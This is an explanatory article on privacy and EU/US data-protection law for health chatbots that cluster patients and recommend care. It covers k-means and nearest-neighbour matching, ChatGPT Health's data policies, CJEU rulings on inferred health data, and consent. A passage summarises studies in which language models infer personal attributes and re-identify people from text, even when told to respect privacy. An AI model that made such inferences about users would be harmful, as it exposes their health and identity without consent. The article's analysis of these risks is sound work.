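# Privacy and data protection when health records and chatbot conversations are used to group patients and recommend care

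## How a health chatbot groups patients and recommends care

Some health services use a chatbot to ask patients about their health, diet, work and habits before care or coaching begins. Software combines the answers from this intake conversation with the patient's medical record, groups patients with similar data, and suggests diet, exercise or treatment based on what similar patients did. This raises questions of privacy (who learns what about a patient) and of data protection, the law on how organisations collect, use and share information about people. Ordinary medical notes raise such questions too, but with grouping, one patient's data also affect other patients' care, and the software produces statements about a patient that the patient never made.

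Ana, a hypothetical patient, is a 43-year-old baker who works nights, has kidney disease and keeps to a low-potassium diet. She and 200 other people have enrolled in a clinic's chatbot coaching programme.

### From the intake conversation to the coach

*Assistive System in Conversational Agent for Health Coaching* (Fadhil, 2019) describes CoachAI, an early design that covers every step such a programme needs. The platform has a web portal for the coach (a physician), a chatbot for the patient, and a recommender, which is a model that selects suggestions for a person using data about that person and similar people. The suggestions go to the coach, not the patient, because the platform is meant to lighten physicians' workload.

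The coach first registers the patient in the portal. The patient then opens Telegram, a commercial messaging service, where the bot asks about body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), physical activity, diet, sleep and profession. The bot's questions follow a decision tree that the developer wrote in advance, but the patient can type almost anything in reply. In a sample exchange, the bot invites the patient to think of it as "your virtual physician". The answers and the patient's health record then go into the recommender, which groups the patients, matches a new patient against them and gives the coach a list of candidate activities. The coach picks from the list and draws up schedules and goals.

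The bot keeps collecting data once the patient has an activity to follow. It asks how the activity went and asks further questions about the patient's motivation and state of mind. The replies go to the coach and to the recommender, which uses them to improve later predictions.

CoachAI is good evidence of how the parts fit together, but it does not show that they help anyone, because Fadhil had not yet tested the system on patients. A trial with an outpatient clinic was only planned. The paper does not discuss consent or privacy. The closest it comes is a remark that Telegram's programming interface provides security.

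Newer work follows the same general pattern. Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health*, proposed a framework that enrols people, segments them by need, and then tailors messages to their traits, circumstances and clinical data. They also cited a median 90-day retention of under 10% for commercial health apps. Most people who answer the opening questions therefore soon stop using the app, but the operator keeps their answers until somebody deletes them. Quan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Driven Precision Nutrition*, listed clustering as a standard machine-learning task, nearest-neighbour matching as a widely used method, and data privacy as an unsolved problem. Some of their nearest-neighbour examples concern foods rather than patients, such as predicting the vitamins missing from a label. The review shows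 that the methods are current but gives less evidence of how many clinics use them to group patients.

### How k-means forms the groups

Clustering means sorting people into groups by the similarity of their data, without labels fixed in advance. The steps that Fadhil lists are those of k-means, a standard method in which the designer chooses the number of groups, k. Suppose Ana's clinic holds these details about her and five other participants, all invented:

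| Patient | Age | Job | Condition | Diet | Sleep (hours a night) | Exercise (hours a week) | Usual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 43 | Night-shift baker | Kidney disease | Low potassium | 5 | 1 | Short walks |
| Ben | 51 | Night security guard | Type 2 diabetes | Low sugar | 4 | 3 | Stationary cycling |
| Carla | 38 | Receptionist (days) | High blood pressure | Low salt | 6 | 2 | Swimming |
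| David | 47 | Teacher | High cholesterol | Low saturated fat | 8 | 5 | Running |
| Elif | 35 | Postal worker | Asthma | No restriction | 7 | 6 | Football |
| Farid | 62 | Retired | Arthritis | Vegetarian | 9 | 7 | Hiking |

To keep the arithmetic small, let the software use only sleep and exercise, so that Ana becomes the point (5, 1), and ask it for two groups. A centroid, the average of a group's members, represents each group. The method tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

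J = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the data of patient i and μⱼ is the centroid of cluster j. The inner sum runs over the patients in one cluster and the outer sum over all the clusters. The squared distance ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences on each measure. Fadhil describes the steps that reduce the overall total but does not give the formula.

1. Choose starting centroids. Random values are common. For two of its groupings CoachAI starts instead from adherence, that is, how faithfully patients follow the activities the coach sets. In this example the centroids start at Ana (5, 1) and Ben (4, 3).
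2. Assign each patient to the nearest centroid. Carla's squared distance is 1² + 1² = 2 from Ana and 2² + 1² = 5 from Ben, so she joins Ana. David, Elif and Farid all lie closer to Ben. At this point J is 81.
3. Move each centroid to the average of its members. Ana and Carla average (5.5, 1.5), and the other four average (7, 5.25). J falls to 23.75.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Ben now has a squared distance of 4.5 from the first centroid and about 14.1 from the second, so he changes groups. The centroids move to (5, 2) and (8, 6), and J falls to 8. Another round moves nobody, and the procedure stops.

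Neither reassigning patients nor moving the centroids can raise J, so the procedure always settles. However, it may not settle on the best grouping, and a different starting point can put the same patient in a different group. Someone also has to interpret each cluster and name it, for example by noticing that Ana, Ben and Carla all sleep little and exercise little. CoachAI's activity groups are named active, moderate and passive.

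### How nearest-neighbour matching finds a suggestion

CoachAI compares a new patient's data with the stored cluster averages, picks the closest cluster and looks up which activities its members do. It also runs a nearest-neighbour search, which measures the distance from the new patient to every other patient and selects the k closest as neighbours. Here k is the number of neighbours, not the number of clusters.

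If Ana is the newcomer, her distances are about 1.4 to Carla, 2.2 to Ben, 5 to David, 5.4 to Elif and 7.2 to Farid. With k set to 2, her nearest neighbours are Carla and Ben, and the candidate activities are swimming and stationary cycling. CoachAI merges candidates like these with those from its adherence clusters, drops activities that resemble each other and sends the rest to the coach.

A clinic that places new patients by centroid alone needs to keep only the group averages and the activities that go with them. It could in principle discard the individual patients' rows, which nearest-neighbour matching requires.

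Both methods also depend heavily on the inputs to the distance calculation. Fadhil includes profession among them but does not explain how a job becomes a number. If the clinic adds a column for night work, with 0 for days and 1 for nights, Carla remains Ana's nearest neighbour. If the clinic codes nights as 2 instead, Ana's squared distance to Carla rises from 3 to 6, while her squared distance to Ben, who also works nights, stays at 5. Ben is then the nearest, so a designer's choice about how to score a job changes whose habits Ana's coach sees first.

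The distance is based on sleep and exercise, so it omits facts that can matter more, such as the condition of Ana's kidneys. If the clinic matched diets in the same way, Carla's low-salt plan would look suitable for Ana. But the plan might include a salt substitute, and some of these are mostly potassium chloride, which a patient on a low-potassium diet generally has to avoid. A coach who knows Ana might catch this. The obvious technical remedy is to give the recommender more of her medical record.

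### Grouping patients and grouping conversations

A company that runs a chatbot may instead cluster conversations to learn what people use it for. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups conversations with the company's Claude models by topic. Such a study produces statistics, such as the share of conversations about kidney diets, and nobody needs to identify Ana afterwards. Her coaching programme, however, has to send her the suggestion. The clinic can remove names from the data while the software processes it, but must keep a way to link the result back to the patient.

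OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, studies use in this second sense. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, a figure based on a "de-identified analysis of conversations". OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* also provides for de-identifying personal data to analyse how people use its services. Neither passage names clustering as the method.

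### Health in ChatGPT

That January announcement introduced a product that connects a chatbot to medical records. OpenAI opened it to adults in the United States on July 23, 2026. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). That figure includes people who had not connected their records, and the company did not report how many had.

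Users can connect records from supported US hospital systems, the primary-care company One Medical and the testing company Function Health. They can also connect Apple Health, which passes on data from wearables and from diet and fitness apps. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that Android users gained access in November. Users may add current conditions, medications and family history. Family history includes information about relatives who have not connected any data themselves.

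ChatGPT then uses the user's own data, for example to explain a laboratory result or suggest a restaurant that suits an allergy. OpenAI's launch post does not describe sorting users into groups or matching them with one another. Health in ChatGPT therefore resembles CoachAI in its intake and use of records, but there is no basis for assuming that it also clusters users.

OpenAI has loosened the limits on how ChatGPT uses health data since January. The first version kept health conversations in a separate space and did not use anything from that space in other chats. Early users held more than 70% of their health-related conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the July version made connected data available in any conversation and, by default, asked for permission each time. In September OpenAI changed that default for new connections. ChatGPT can now use the data when relevant without asking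 each time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, unless the user attempts a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI made the change because more than 70% of Health users had already turned off the prompts. Users can turn them back on.

OpenAI promises to encrypt stored data and to delete synced data from its systems within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Anything that has already entered a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also create memories, the notes it keeps for later chats, from conversations, but not directly from synced records. If Ana connected her record, asked about a potassium reading and then disconnected, the synced reading would be deleted but the chat about it would remain. According to OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, written for the earlier version, disconnecting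 also deletes the records held by b.well, the company that supplies the link to US healthcare providers.

OpenAI has narrowed its promise about training. In July it promised not to train its foundation models on connected records or the conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, 2026, keeps that promise for the synced data and also rules out using the data to target advertisements. However, OpenAI may now use conversations that reference the data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Ana's potassium reading would not be used for training as part of her record, but it could be if it appeared in a chat and she had not turned off model improvement. The notice also allows OpenAI to share data with vendors for purposes such as hosting, customer service and safety monitoring,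 and with others where the law requires it. OpenAI says it does not sell the data.

A clinic like Ana's would need a different product. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says the consumer version is not intended for clinical use and directs healthcare providers to separate versions. In September OpenAI also announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*).

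### Whom the GDPR and HIPAA bind

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly all handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It applies in every sector, to a bakery that keeps sick notes as well as to a hospital or a fitness app. The controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, has the main duties. Processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, have some duties too. The law applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever they process the data, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If Ana's clinic were in Lisbon, it would be the controller, and the chatbot's supplier would normally be a processor unless it began to use her data for its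 own purposes.

The United States has no federal law that broad. Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects health information depends on who holds it. Its privacy rules bind health insurers, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and healthcare providers that send bills and similar transactions electronically. They also bind "business associates", the contractors that handle patient information for these organizations. If Ana's clinic were in Chicago, HIPAA would very likely bind both the clinic and its chatbot supplier. It would not cover a copy of her record that Ana put in a consumer health app, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) noted.

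### Where the pipeline copies, infers and discloses data

In a programme on CoachAI's pattern, Ana's data multiply, change or pass to someone else at these points:

1. Ana types her answers into a messaging app, and the company behind the app handles them before the clinic does.
2. The chatbot forwards the answers to the coach's portal, where staff can read what she told it about her sleep, diet and job.
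3. The clinic copies her health record out of the system her doctors use and into the recommender.
4. The software turns her answers into numbers, under rules that somebody else chose for scoring things like night work.
5. Clustering assigns her to a group, and a label such as "passive" may follow. This is inferred data: a fact about Ana that the software worked out and she did not supply.
6. Her values enter the group's centroid, which the clinic stores and uses to place other people.
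7. Nearest-neighbour matching compares her row with each newcomer's, and her habits may reach a stranger as a suggestion.
8. When the coach suggests swimming to Ana, she can guess that a patient like her swims. The coach may be able to look up which one.
9. The follow-up questions add her motivation and mood to both the portal and the recommender.
10. If an outside supplier hosts the chatbot or the model, that supplier and its own vendors may hold further copies, and chat histories can outlast the connection to the record they came from.

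## When diet, job and group membership count as health data

Ana's clinic keeps her diet, her night shifts and the label the software gave her in the same file as her kidney diagnosis, and it has to know whether the law treats all of these as health data. Health data are special category data, so the GDPR forbids their use unless a listed exception applies. Personal data outside the special categories need only an ordinary legal ground, such as a contract.

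### What the GDPR means by health data

Article 4(15) defines "data concerning health" as personal data "related to the physical or mental health of a natural person" that "reveal information about his or her health status". This includes data about the healthcare a person receives. Recital 35, quoted in full in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2024), covers past, current and future health. Its examples include disability, medical history and "disease risk", whether the information comes from a doctor, a device or some other source. Recitals are part of a law's preamble, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.

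Even without her diagnosis, Ana's low-potassium diet implies that she has an illness, because few people restrict potassium unless a doctor has told them to. A cluster label such as "low adherence" is inferred data, and it can be wrong even if everyone answered truthfully and the program ran as designed.

Statements about health are less clear-cut in a chat than in a medical record, because patients may write that they suspect an illness, that a test ruled it out, or that their mother has it. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (Yan and Liu, 2026) sets out grading rules for Chinese online consultations. A confirmed HIV infection gets the highest of five sensitivity levels, while a suspected or excluded one gets level 2. The GDPR's definition of health data has no such scale. On its wording, a message that Ana does not have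 diabetes is health data, just as a diagnosis is, because it reveals something about her health status. A message about her mother's diabetes is health data about her mother if someone could identify the mother.

Whether a fact is health data can also depend on who holds it. Ana's job title on the bakery's payroll is not health data. But recital 35 includes information that a provider collects when registering somebody for healthcare, so her job title probably becomes health data when she gives it to the clinic at intake. This rule applies only if the programme is healthcare in the EU sense, roughly a service from health professionals to assess, maintain or restore health. A clinic's programme for people with kidney disease very likely qualifies. A step-counting app that an employer buys for its staff may not, in which case the data's status depends on what they reveal about a person's health.

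### How far "reveal" stretches

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide each case. Its rulings on indirect disclosure together give the test a clinic would have to apply, though none of them involved clustering.

The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), usually called OT after the anonymous applicant, concerned a Lithuanian law against conflicts of interest. OT ran an environmental body that received public money, and in 2018 the national ethics commission found that he had not filed a declaration of his private interests. The law required the commission to publish such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. A reader can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from that name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

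The Court held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" someone's sexual orientation counts as using special category data. There was a reasonable argument for excluding such deductions, based on the wording of Article 9 of the GDPR, which contains the ban. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" religious beliefs or political opinions but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction, partly because Article 4(15) defines health data by what they reveal.

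In Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21, July 2023), the CJEU applied the same idea to web tracking. Meta recorded Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps through cookies and embedded buttons, linked the visits to their accounts and used the combined data. Germany's competition authority objected. The Court held that when people visit sites or apps related to a sensitive category, collecting and linking those visits is special category processing if the data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else. It left the German court to decide whether Meta's data could reveal such information.

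Under that judgment, the ban also applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and cannot separate them at the time, one sensitive item brings the whole block under the ban. An intake conversation comes close to being such a block. When asked about her shifts, Ana might mention her hours, her last potassium reading and feeling low in one message, which the chatbot stores whole.

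The ruling closest to the question of diet is Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), which the CJEU's *GDPR* (2024) summarises. A German pharmacist had sold medicines on Amazon since 2017, including non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. A rival sued him for using customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court held that a customer's name, delivery address and order details are health data because they link a person to a medicine and so to its uses. This applies even if the customer might be buying for someone else, because a probable link is enough.

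Szpunar, the Court's adviser in the case, had reached the opposite conclusion. According to LexBlog, he thought that nobody can deduce a customer's state of health from such an order "with sufficient probability". The disagreement was therefore about how likely a deduction has to be before the order counts as health data, and the Court settled it without naming a threshold.

Two years later, in July 2026, the CJEU set a limit in *Case C-474/24* (2026), known as NADA Austria. The case concerned athletes whom Austrian bodies had banned for doping. The authorities published each athlete's name, sport, offence and ban, and one authority also named the substance. The Court repeated that data are health data if they can reveal someone's health status through "collation or deduction". But it held that a doping ban alone does not reveal this, and that even the name of the substance is generally not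 enough. The name can become health data when combined with other information, for example if the athlete took the substance for a specific medical condition and never applied for permission.

Both the athlete's substance and the pharmacy customer's medicine link a named person to a drug. The most plausible reason for the different results is that people usually buy medicine to treat something, whereas a banned athlete has an obvious other motive, improving performance. If that is right, whether a fact counts as health data depends on its most likely explanation, given whatever else the holder of the data knows.

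### Four hard cases

Ana's low-potassium diet is the easiest case. It most likely has a medical explanation, and under Lindenapotheke a probable link to health is enough, so the diet is health data even when held by a meal-delivery firm that knows nothing about her kidneys. Carla's low-salt diet is less clear, because many healthy people cut down on salt and the diet reveals little without her blood pressure or some other clue. The clinic has that information, so the difference between the two diets hardly matters there.

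If another participant asks the chatbot for halal recipes, the request probably reveals nothing about health. But Article 9 also protects religious beliefs, and OT makes it hard to argue that an indirect clue to religion falls outside it. The participant may not be Muslim and may simply cook for someone who is, but after Meta, the clinic cannot use a wrong inference as a defence. The clinic therefore holds a kind of special category data it did not set out to collect, and an exception that covers its use of health data will not automatically cover this use. The recommender may also start to group people partly by religion, since people who share dietary rules will have similar data.

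A job is harder to classify. A participant who sprays lacquer in a furniture workshop breathes solvent vapour all day, and long exposure to some solvents can damage the nerves. "Disease risk" is on recital 35's list, but nearly every job carries some risk, and a job title describes what a worker does, not how the worker's body has responded. NADA Austria suggests that the title alone is not health data. If the software then uses the title to calculate that this man has a raised risk of nerve damage and stores the result under his name, that result is health data on almost any reading. The same applies to Ana's night work, which is an ordinary fact on a roster until a model uses it to calculate a score for poor sleep.

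The label "low adherence" describes behaviour, but it is very likely health data when it has Ana's name on it. An adherence label like those in Fadhil's CoachAI design reveals that she is receiving care and how she responds to it, and Article 4(15) expressly includes data about care. The label is still health data if it is false, as it would be if the chatbot asked at noon whether she had taken her walk and the software counted her silence as failure when she was asleep after a shift.

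No court has ruled on a cluster label, so these answers rely on the reasoning in the cases above and could be wrong. The answer for the solvent example is the least certain of the four.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

If the test is what somebody could deduce from the data, the result depends on how good the available methods of deduction are. In 2022 the Court had in mind a reader who sees a partner's name on a website. Language models now make it easy to combine small clues from a whole conversation.

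Staab and colleagues' *Beyond Memorization* (2023) drew attention to this with an experiment on comments from 520 Reddit profiles. People labelled what the comments revealed about eight attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and location, and language models then guessed the same attributes. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model named the city. The eight attributes did not include health, and the researchers could score guesses only where human labellers had worked out an answer.

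More recent experiments have mostly tested a harder task, naming the person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) began with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to a web page about their lives or work. A language model extracted facts from the pages, and GPT-5.4-mini used them to write a simulated interview with each person about AI at work. It was told to hint at identifying details instead of stating them. Reviewers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty human judges could not tell a sample of these interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time.

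A check of the finished interviews found that 30.8% of the extracted facts were stated openly and another 21.6% were only implied. About two in five of the facts a reader could learn were therefore never stated. Wen and Li had fifteen model configurations try to identify the speaker. The five best succeeded in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Without web search, three of the models still identified the speaker in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using only what they had learned in training.

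Telling the models to respect privacy made them less likely to name people but did much less to stop them revealing other details. In one comparison, the instruction cut their accuracy at identifying the person from 75.1% to 21.6%, but 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described the details that set the person apart. The 58% may matter more to someone worried about health data, since an employer or insurer who already knows the person's name needs only the details.

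These rates would probably be lower for Ana. Everyone in the AgentDoxx set had a public web page and had chosen to talk about themselves online, and few night-shift bakers have as much information about themselves online. Neither experiment measured how often a model can infer an illness, but the intake conversation gives a model more information than a Reddit thread does. If Ana never mentioned her kidneys and wrote only that she boils her potatoes twice, avoids bananas and has blood tests every three months, a dietitian would guess the reason, and a current model very likely would too. It is an open question how the Court would treat an inference that only a model could make.

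### Harm from a prediction

Privacy law has traditionally focused on someone learning a true fact about an identified person. Several writers have argued that this focus misses a harm that grouping makes common, in which a guess based on other people's data hurts a person without anyone being re-identified.

Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot edited the book that gave the idea its usual name, *Group Privacy* (2017). They pointed out that analysts often study how a type of person behaves, and act on the type, without being interested in any one person. Floridi had earlier compared this to fishing for a shoal of sardines, where protecting one sardine at a time does little good. He concluded that a group can itself have a right to privacy, beyond the rights of its members.

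That conclusion is hard to apply when software creates the groups. Members of a trade union or a congregation know that they belong, and somebody can speak for them. Patients in a k-means cluster don't know that they belong to it and have nobody to speak for them, and the cluster's membership can change whenever the clinic runs the program again. It is hard to say who would exercise the cluster's right or consent on its behalf. This difficulty weakens the proposed solution more than the account of the problem.

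In *Predictive Privacy* (2021), Rainer Mühlhoff argues that an organisation violates a person's predictive privacy when it uses data about many other people to predict sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could affect their welfare or freedom. Each volunteer in a programme like Ana's may give data freely and lose nothing by it, but their combined data can be used to predict things about someone who refused to share their own.

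In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that data protection law gives people much more control over the data that go into an analysis than over the conclusions that come out. As a remedy, they proposed that an organisation should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance. These are inferences that are hard to verify and that invade privacy or damage reputation. The organisation would explain why the input data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result. Ana's clinic would have to defend treating unanswered noon messages as evidence of low adherence, and would struggle to do so. EU law already contains parts of such a right, including rules on automated decisions, but not the full duty of justification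 that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed.

### An employer that receives only group labels

Suppose the bakery where Ana works helps pay for the coaching programme and asks how its staff are doing. The clinic wants to protect them, so it sends only the group labels, not diagnoses, conversations or test results.

If the labels come with names, patients have little protection. The bakery knows that the programme is for people with long-term conditions, so Ana's manager can infer from "Ana: low adherence" that she has one and that, according to the software, she is not looking after it. This is health data even without the word "kidney". That would be less certain if the programme were open to all staff. "Passive" would then mean only that she exercises little, which is true of many healthy people, and the clinic could cite NADA Austria to argue that the label is not health data.

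The clinic might therefore send only totals. Of the 20 people on the night shift, 8 have joined, and the software put 6 of them in the passive group. The totals include no names, and they are no longer personal data if the groups are large enough that nobody can be singled out. But the manager now believes that most night workers are passive, and 12 people on the shift never joined. If the same proportion of those 12 are passive, that makes 9, and a manager who treats all 12 as passive is wrong about the other 3. The manager may be wrong about more, because people who sign up for coaching may differ from those who don't.

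One of the 12 is Nuno, who declined to join because he did not want his employer to know about his health. If the manager writes "probably passive, sick-leave risk" beside his name, the bakery has created inferred data about him. The GDPR covers that note, and because it mentions sick leave, there is a good case for calling it health data whether or not it is accurate. Nuno therefore has rights over the note, but he can use them only if he learns that it exists. This closely matches the situation Mühlhoff describes, because the guess about Nuno is based on data his colleagues supplied.

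The group privacy argument is most persuasive if the manager writes nothing down and the bakery stops offering supervisor training to the night shift. Ana and Nuno both lose out, but there is no record about either of them to correct or delete. Ana can ask whether the clinic was entitled to use her data to produce the totals, but data protection law offers her very little against the decision itself. To challenge that, she would have to look to employment or discrimination law.

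The programme gives a manager a figure, 6 out of 8, that looks like evidence and comes from a clinic. It is reasonable to doubt how much the labels add, because a manager can hold prejudices about night workers without software. Taylor, Mühlhoff, Wachter and their co-authors argue that such harm can occur and explain how, but they do not measure how often employers act this way.

### If every inference counts

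Taken literally, a test based on what data can reveal has no obvious limit. A supermarket receipt reveals something about diet, a photograph shows glasses, and a roster shows who works nights. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, an early legal commentary, described the OT ruling as a very broad reading with significant consequences for organisations that handle personal data. In *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2*, Barczentewicz complained that the Court gave little guidance on when browsing data become sensitive.

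Treating almost everything as health data raises a practical worry as well as a logical one. A grocer would have to ask for explicit consent as often as a hospital does, customers would learn to click through the requests, and a kidney diagnosis would end up with no more protection than a grocery order. The problem gets worse as software gets better at inferring people's health from other data, because more data then counts as health data without any change in the law.

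NADA Austria partly answers this question. The Court declined to treat every drug linked to a name as health data. A fact must be capable of revealing something about health in its actual context, and a possible connection between a substance and an illness is generally not enough. The roster therefore doesn't count as health data, and most supermarket receipts probably don't either. But the judgment sets no probability threshold, so a business can't tell from it whether a 30% chance of illness is enough.

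Every narrower rule has a drawback. If only stated illnesses counted, a company could stop asking about kidney disease and infer it from purchases instead, and it would face less supervision than if it had asked. In Meta, the Court rejected a rule based on purpose, under which data would count as health data only when the organisation is trying to learn about health. That rule would helpfully exempt the grocer while still covering a company that searches receipts for signs of illness. But the rejection was sensible because a chatbot, as in the intake conversation, receives sensitive details that nobody asked for, and they can hurt Ana just as much if they leak.

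A legislator could also list what counts as health data. The Chinese health-data standard that Yan and Liu worked from puts lifestyle information under "health status", next to symptoms and laboratory results, so a clinic there need not debate whether diet counts. Such a broad category is workable because the standard also sorts data into five levels with different controls. Article 9 has no levels, and its ban either applies to data or does not, so the definition of health data matters much more.

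Health data can also be used under certain exceptions. The Court pointed out in NADA Austria that even if the athletes' details were health data, the authorities could publish them under one of these exceptions. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the Court reads the exceptions strictly, and a small firm may find it cheaper to drop a useful service than to work out which exception applies.

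The boundary between ordinary data and health data makes little difference to Ana's clinic. It already holds her diagnosis in the same file as her diet, job and label, and it would be reckless to treat any of them as ordinary data. The boundary matters far more to organisations that know only one or two things about her. The bakery can treat its shift roster like the rest of its payroll records, but if its canteen starts to record a standing order for low-potassium meals under her name, it has health data.

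## Consent to a conversation and consent to being grouped

Ana's clinic holds health data about her, so it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR before it can use them. The best-known exception is the patient's explicit consent. The clinic may think it already has that because Ana answered the chatbot's questions voluntarily.

### The conditions for valid consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit, and the person can withdraw it at any time. If challenged, the clinic has to prove that Ana's consent met these conditions.

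The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its guidance does not bind courts, but its members would investigate a clinic. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) set out how these authorities interpret each condition for valid consent.

Ana's consent is free only if she can refuse it, or withdraw it later, without suffering for it. In its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the EDPB accepts that patients can consent freely unless their condition severely affects them.

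A clinic is more likely to fail this condition by bundling. If Ana can get coaching only by also allowing a use of her data that the coaching does not need, the law presumes that her consent is not free. The EDPB gives the example of a lifestyle app that asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, although the app can work without it. If a user later withdraws permission and the app then does less, her consent was never valid, and the company has to delete the movement data. A clinic would be in the same position if it gave Ana worse suggestions because she kept her data out of the pool.

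Consent must also be specific, so people must have a separate choice for each purpose. In another of the EDPB's examples, a cable company has its subscribers' consent to suggest films based on what they watch, but it needs new consent before it lets other firms target them with advertising. The example does not cover using one subscriber's habits to choose films for another, which is closer to what Ana's clinic does.

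For her consent to be informed, Ana has to know at least who the controller is, what data it will use, the purpose of each use and that she can withdraw. The clinic has to tell her, in plain words and outside the small print, that software will compare her with other participants and use her answers to choose suggestions for those participants, but it does not have to explain k-means, the grouping algorithm. CoachAI's invitation to treat the bot as "your virtual physician" would not help her understand this, because it suggests medical confidentiality while her answers pass through a messaging company.

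Ana takes a clear action when she types "I work nights", but she is only describing her schedule and has not agreed to any use of her data. Explicit consent needs an express statement, such as a ticked box beside a sentence that names the health data and how it will be used. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so if Ana agreed with one tap, the clinic cannot make her write a letter to withdraw.

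Her answers alone are therefore not legally valid consent, although the clinic could validly request consent at the start of the chat. Many people would still say that she agreed in the ordinary sense, and that the form is a technicality.

### The argument that answering is agreeing

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Ana chose to type the facts about her sleep, diet and work.
2. By typing them, she permitted the clinic to use them for her care.
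3. Grouping patients is part of her care.
4. So she consented to being grouped.

This argument is somewhat persuasive. If Ana tells a nurse that she is allergic to penicillin, she expects the nurse to act on it and would find it absurd to be asked to sign a consent form first.

But even if the first three statements were true, the fourth would not quite follow, because people can agree to a whole without agreeing to a part that nobody mentioned. A patient who agrees to an operation at a teaching hospital has not agreed to let students watch, even if the hospital considers teaching part of its care. Patients don't expect to approve every detail, such as the brand of thermometer. But the clinic has to mention the parts that a reasonable patient might object to, and those probably include using her data to benefit strangers.

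### Did Ana choose what to type?

The first premise is false for some of the data, because Ana did not type the health record that the clinic copied into the recommender, or the label "low adherence". She did type other facts, but a chatbot may draw out more than a person would otherwise decide to share.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. The researchers used a language model to search the users' messages for private details, and about 8% of the conversations contained some. Among the 2,036 conversations longer than roughly 15,000 characters, 407 contained private details, 1,182 in total. Of those details, 709 (60%) came in the final quarter of the conversation and 149 in the first quarter.

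People may lower their guard as a chat goes on, or, as Mollaeefar and colleagues point out, they may describe a problem in general terms first and add specifics when the solution requires them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. High-risk details were somewhat less concentrated at the end (54%) than details overall, which would be surprising if growing trust were the main cause.

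The sample also differs from a clinic's patients. Everyone in it had created a public link, and under 4% of the details found were about health. In a check, the model missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which human reviewers saw a privacy problem. In an intake conversation like CoachAI's, the designer fixes the order of the questions, so if the bot asks about mood last, Ana will mention her mood last, however much she trusts it.

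Private chat histories contain much more about health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health data in 21% of them. This included diet, exercise and sleep, so not all of these chats necessarily revealed an illness. The model rated 3.6% as high or extreme privacy risks, for example because they combined a stigmatised condition with a precise location.

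Patients' accounts help explain why they share so much with chatbots. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues asked 25 patients in China to keep diaries for four weeks about their use of chatbots and doctors. The 587 entries covered conditions from kidney stones to cancer, and 24 of the 25 patients had asked a chatbot about diet. A woman with a knee condition said she could be "completely unreserved" with the chatbot, whereas some doctors seemed impatient. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, a 2026 study of people who use chatbots for mental health, also said they told chatbots things they would not tell another person, because doing so felt private and free of judgment.

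Cao and colleagues were not mainly studying privacy, and most of their participants were women in their twenties who already used chatbots. Still, the openness these researchers describe has medical value, because a patient who admits to a chatbot that she skips meals may get better advice than one who hides it from a doctor. But she may be thinking only of the reply, not of the record she is creating.

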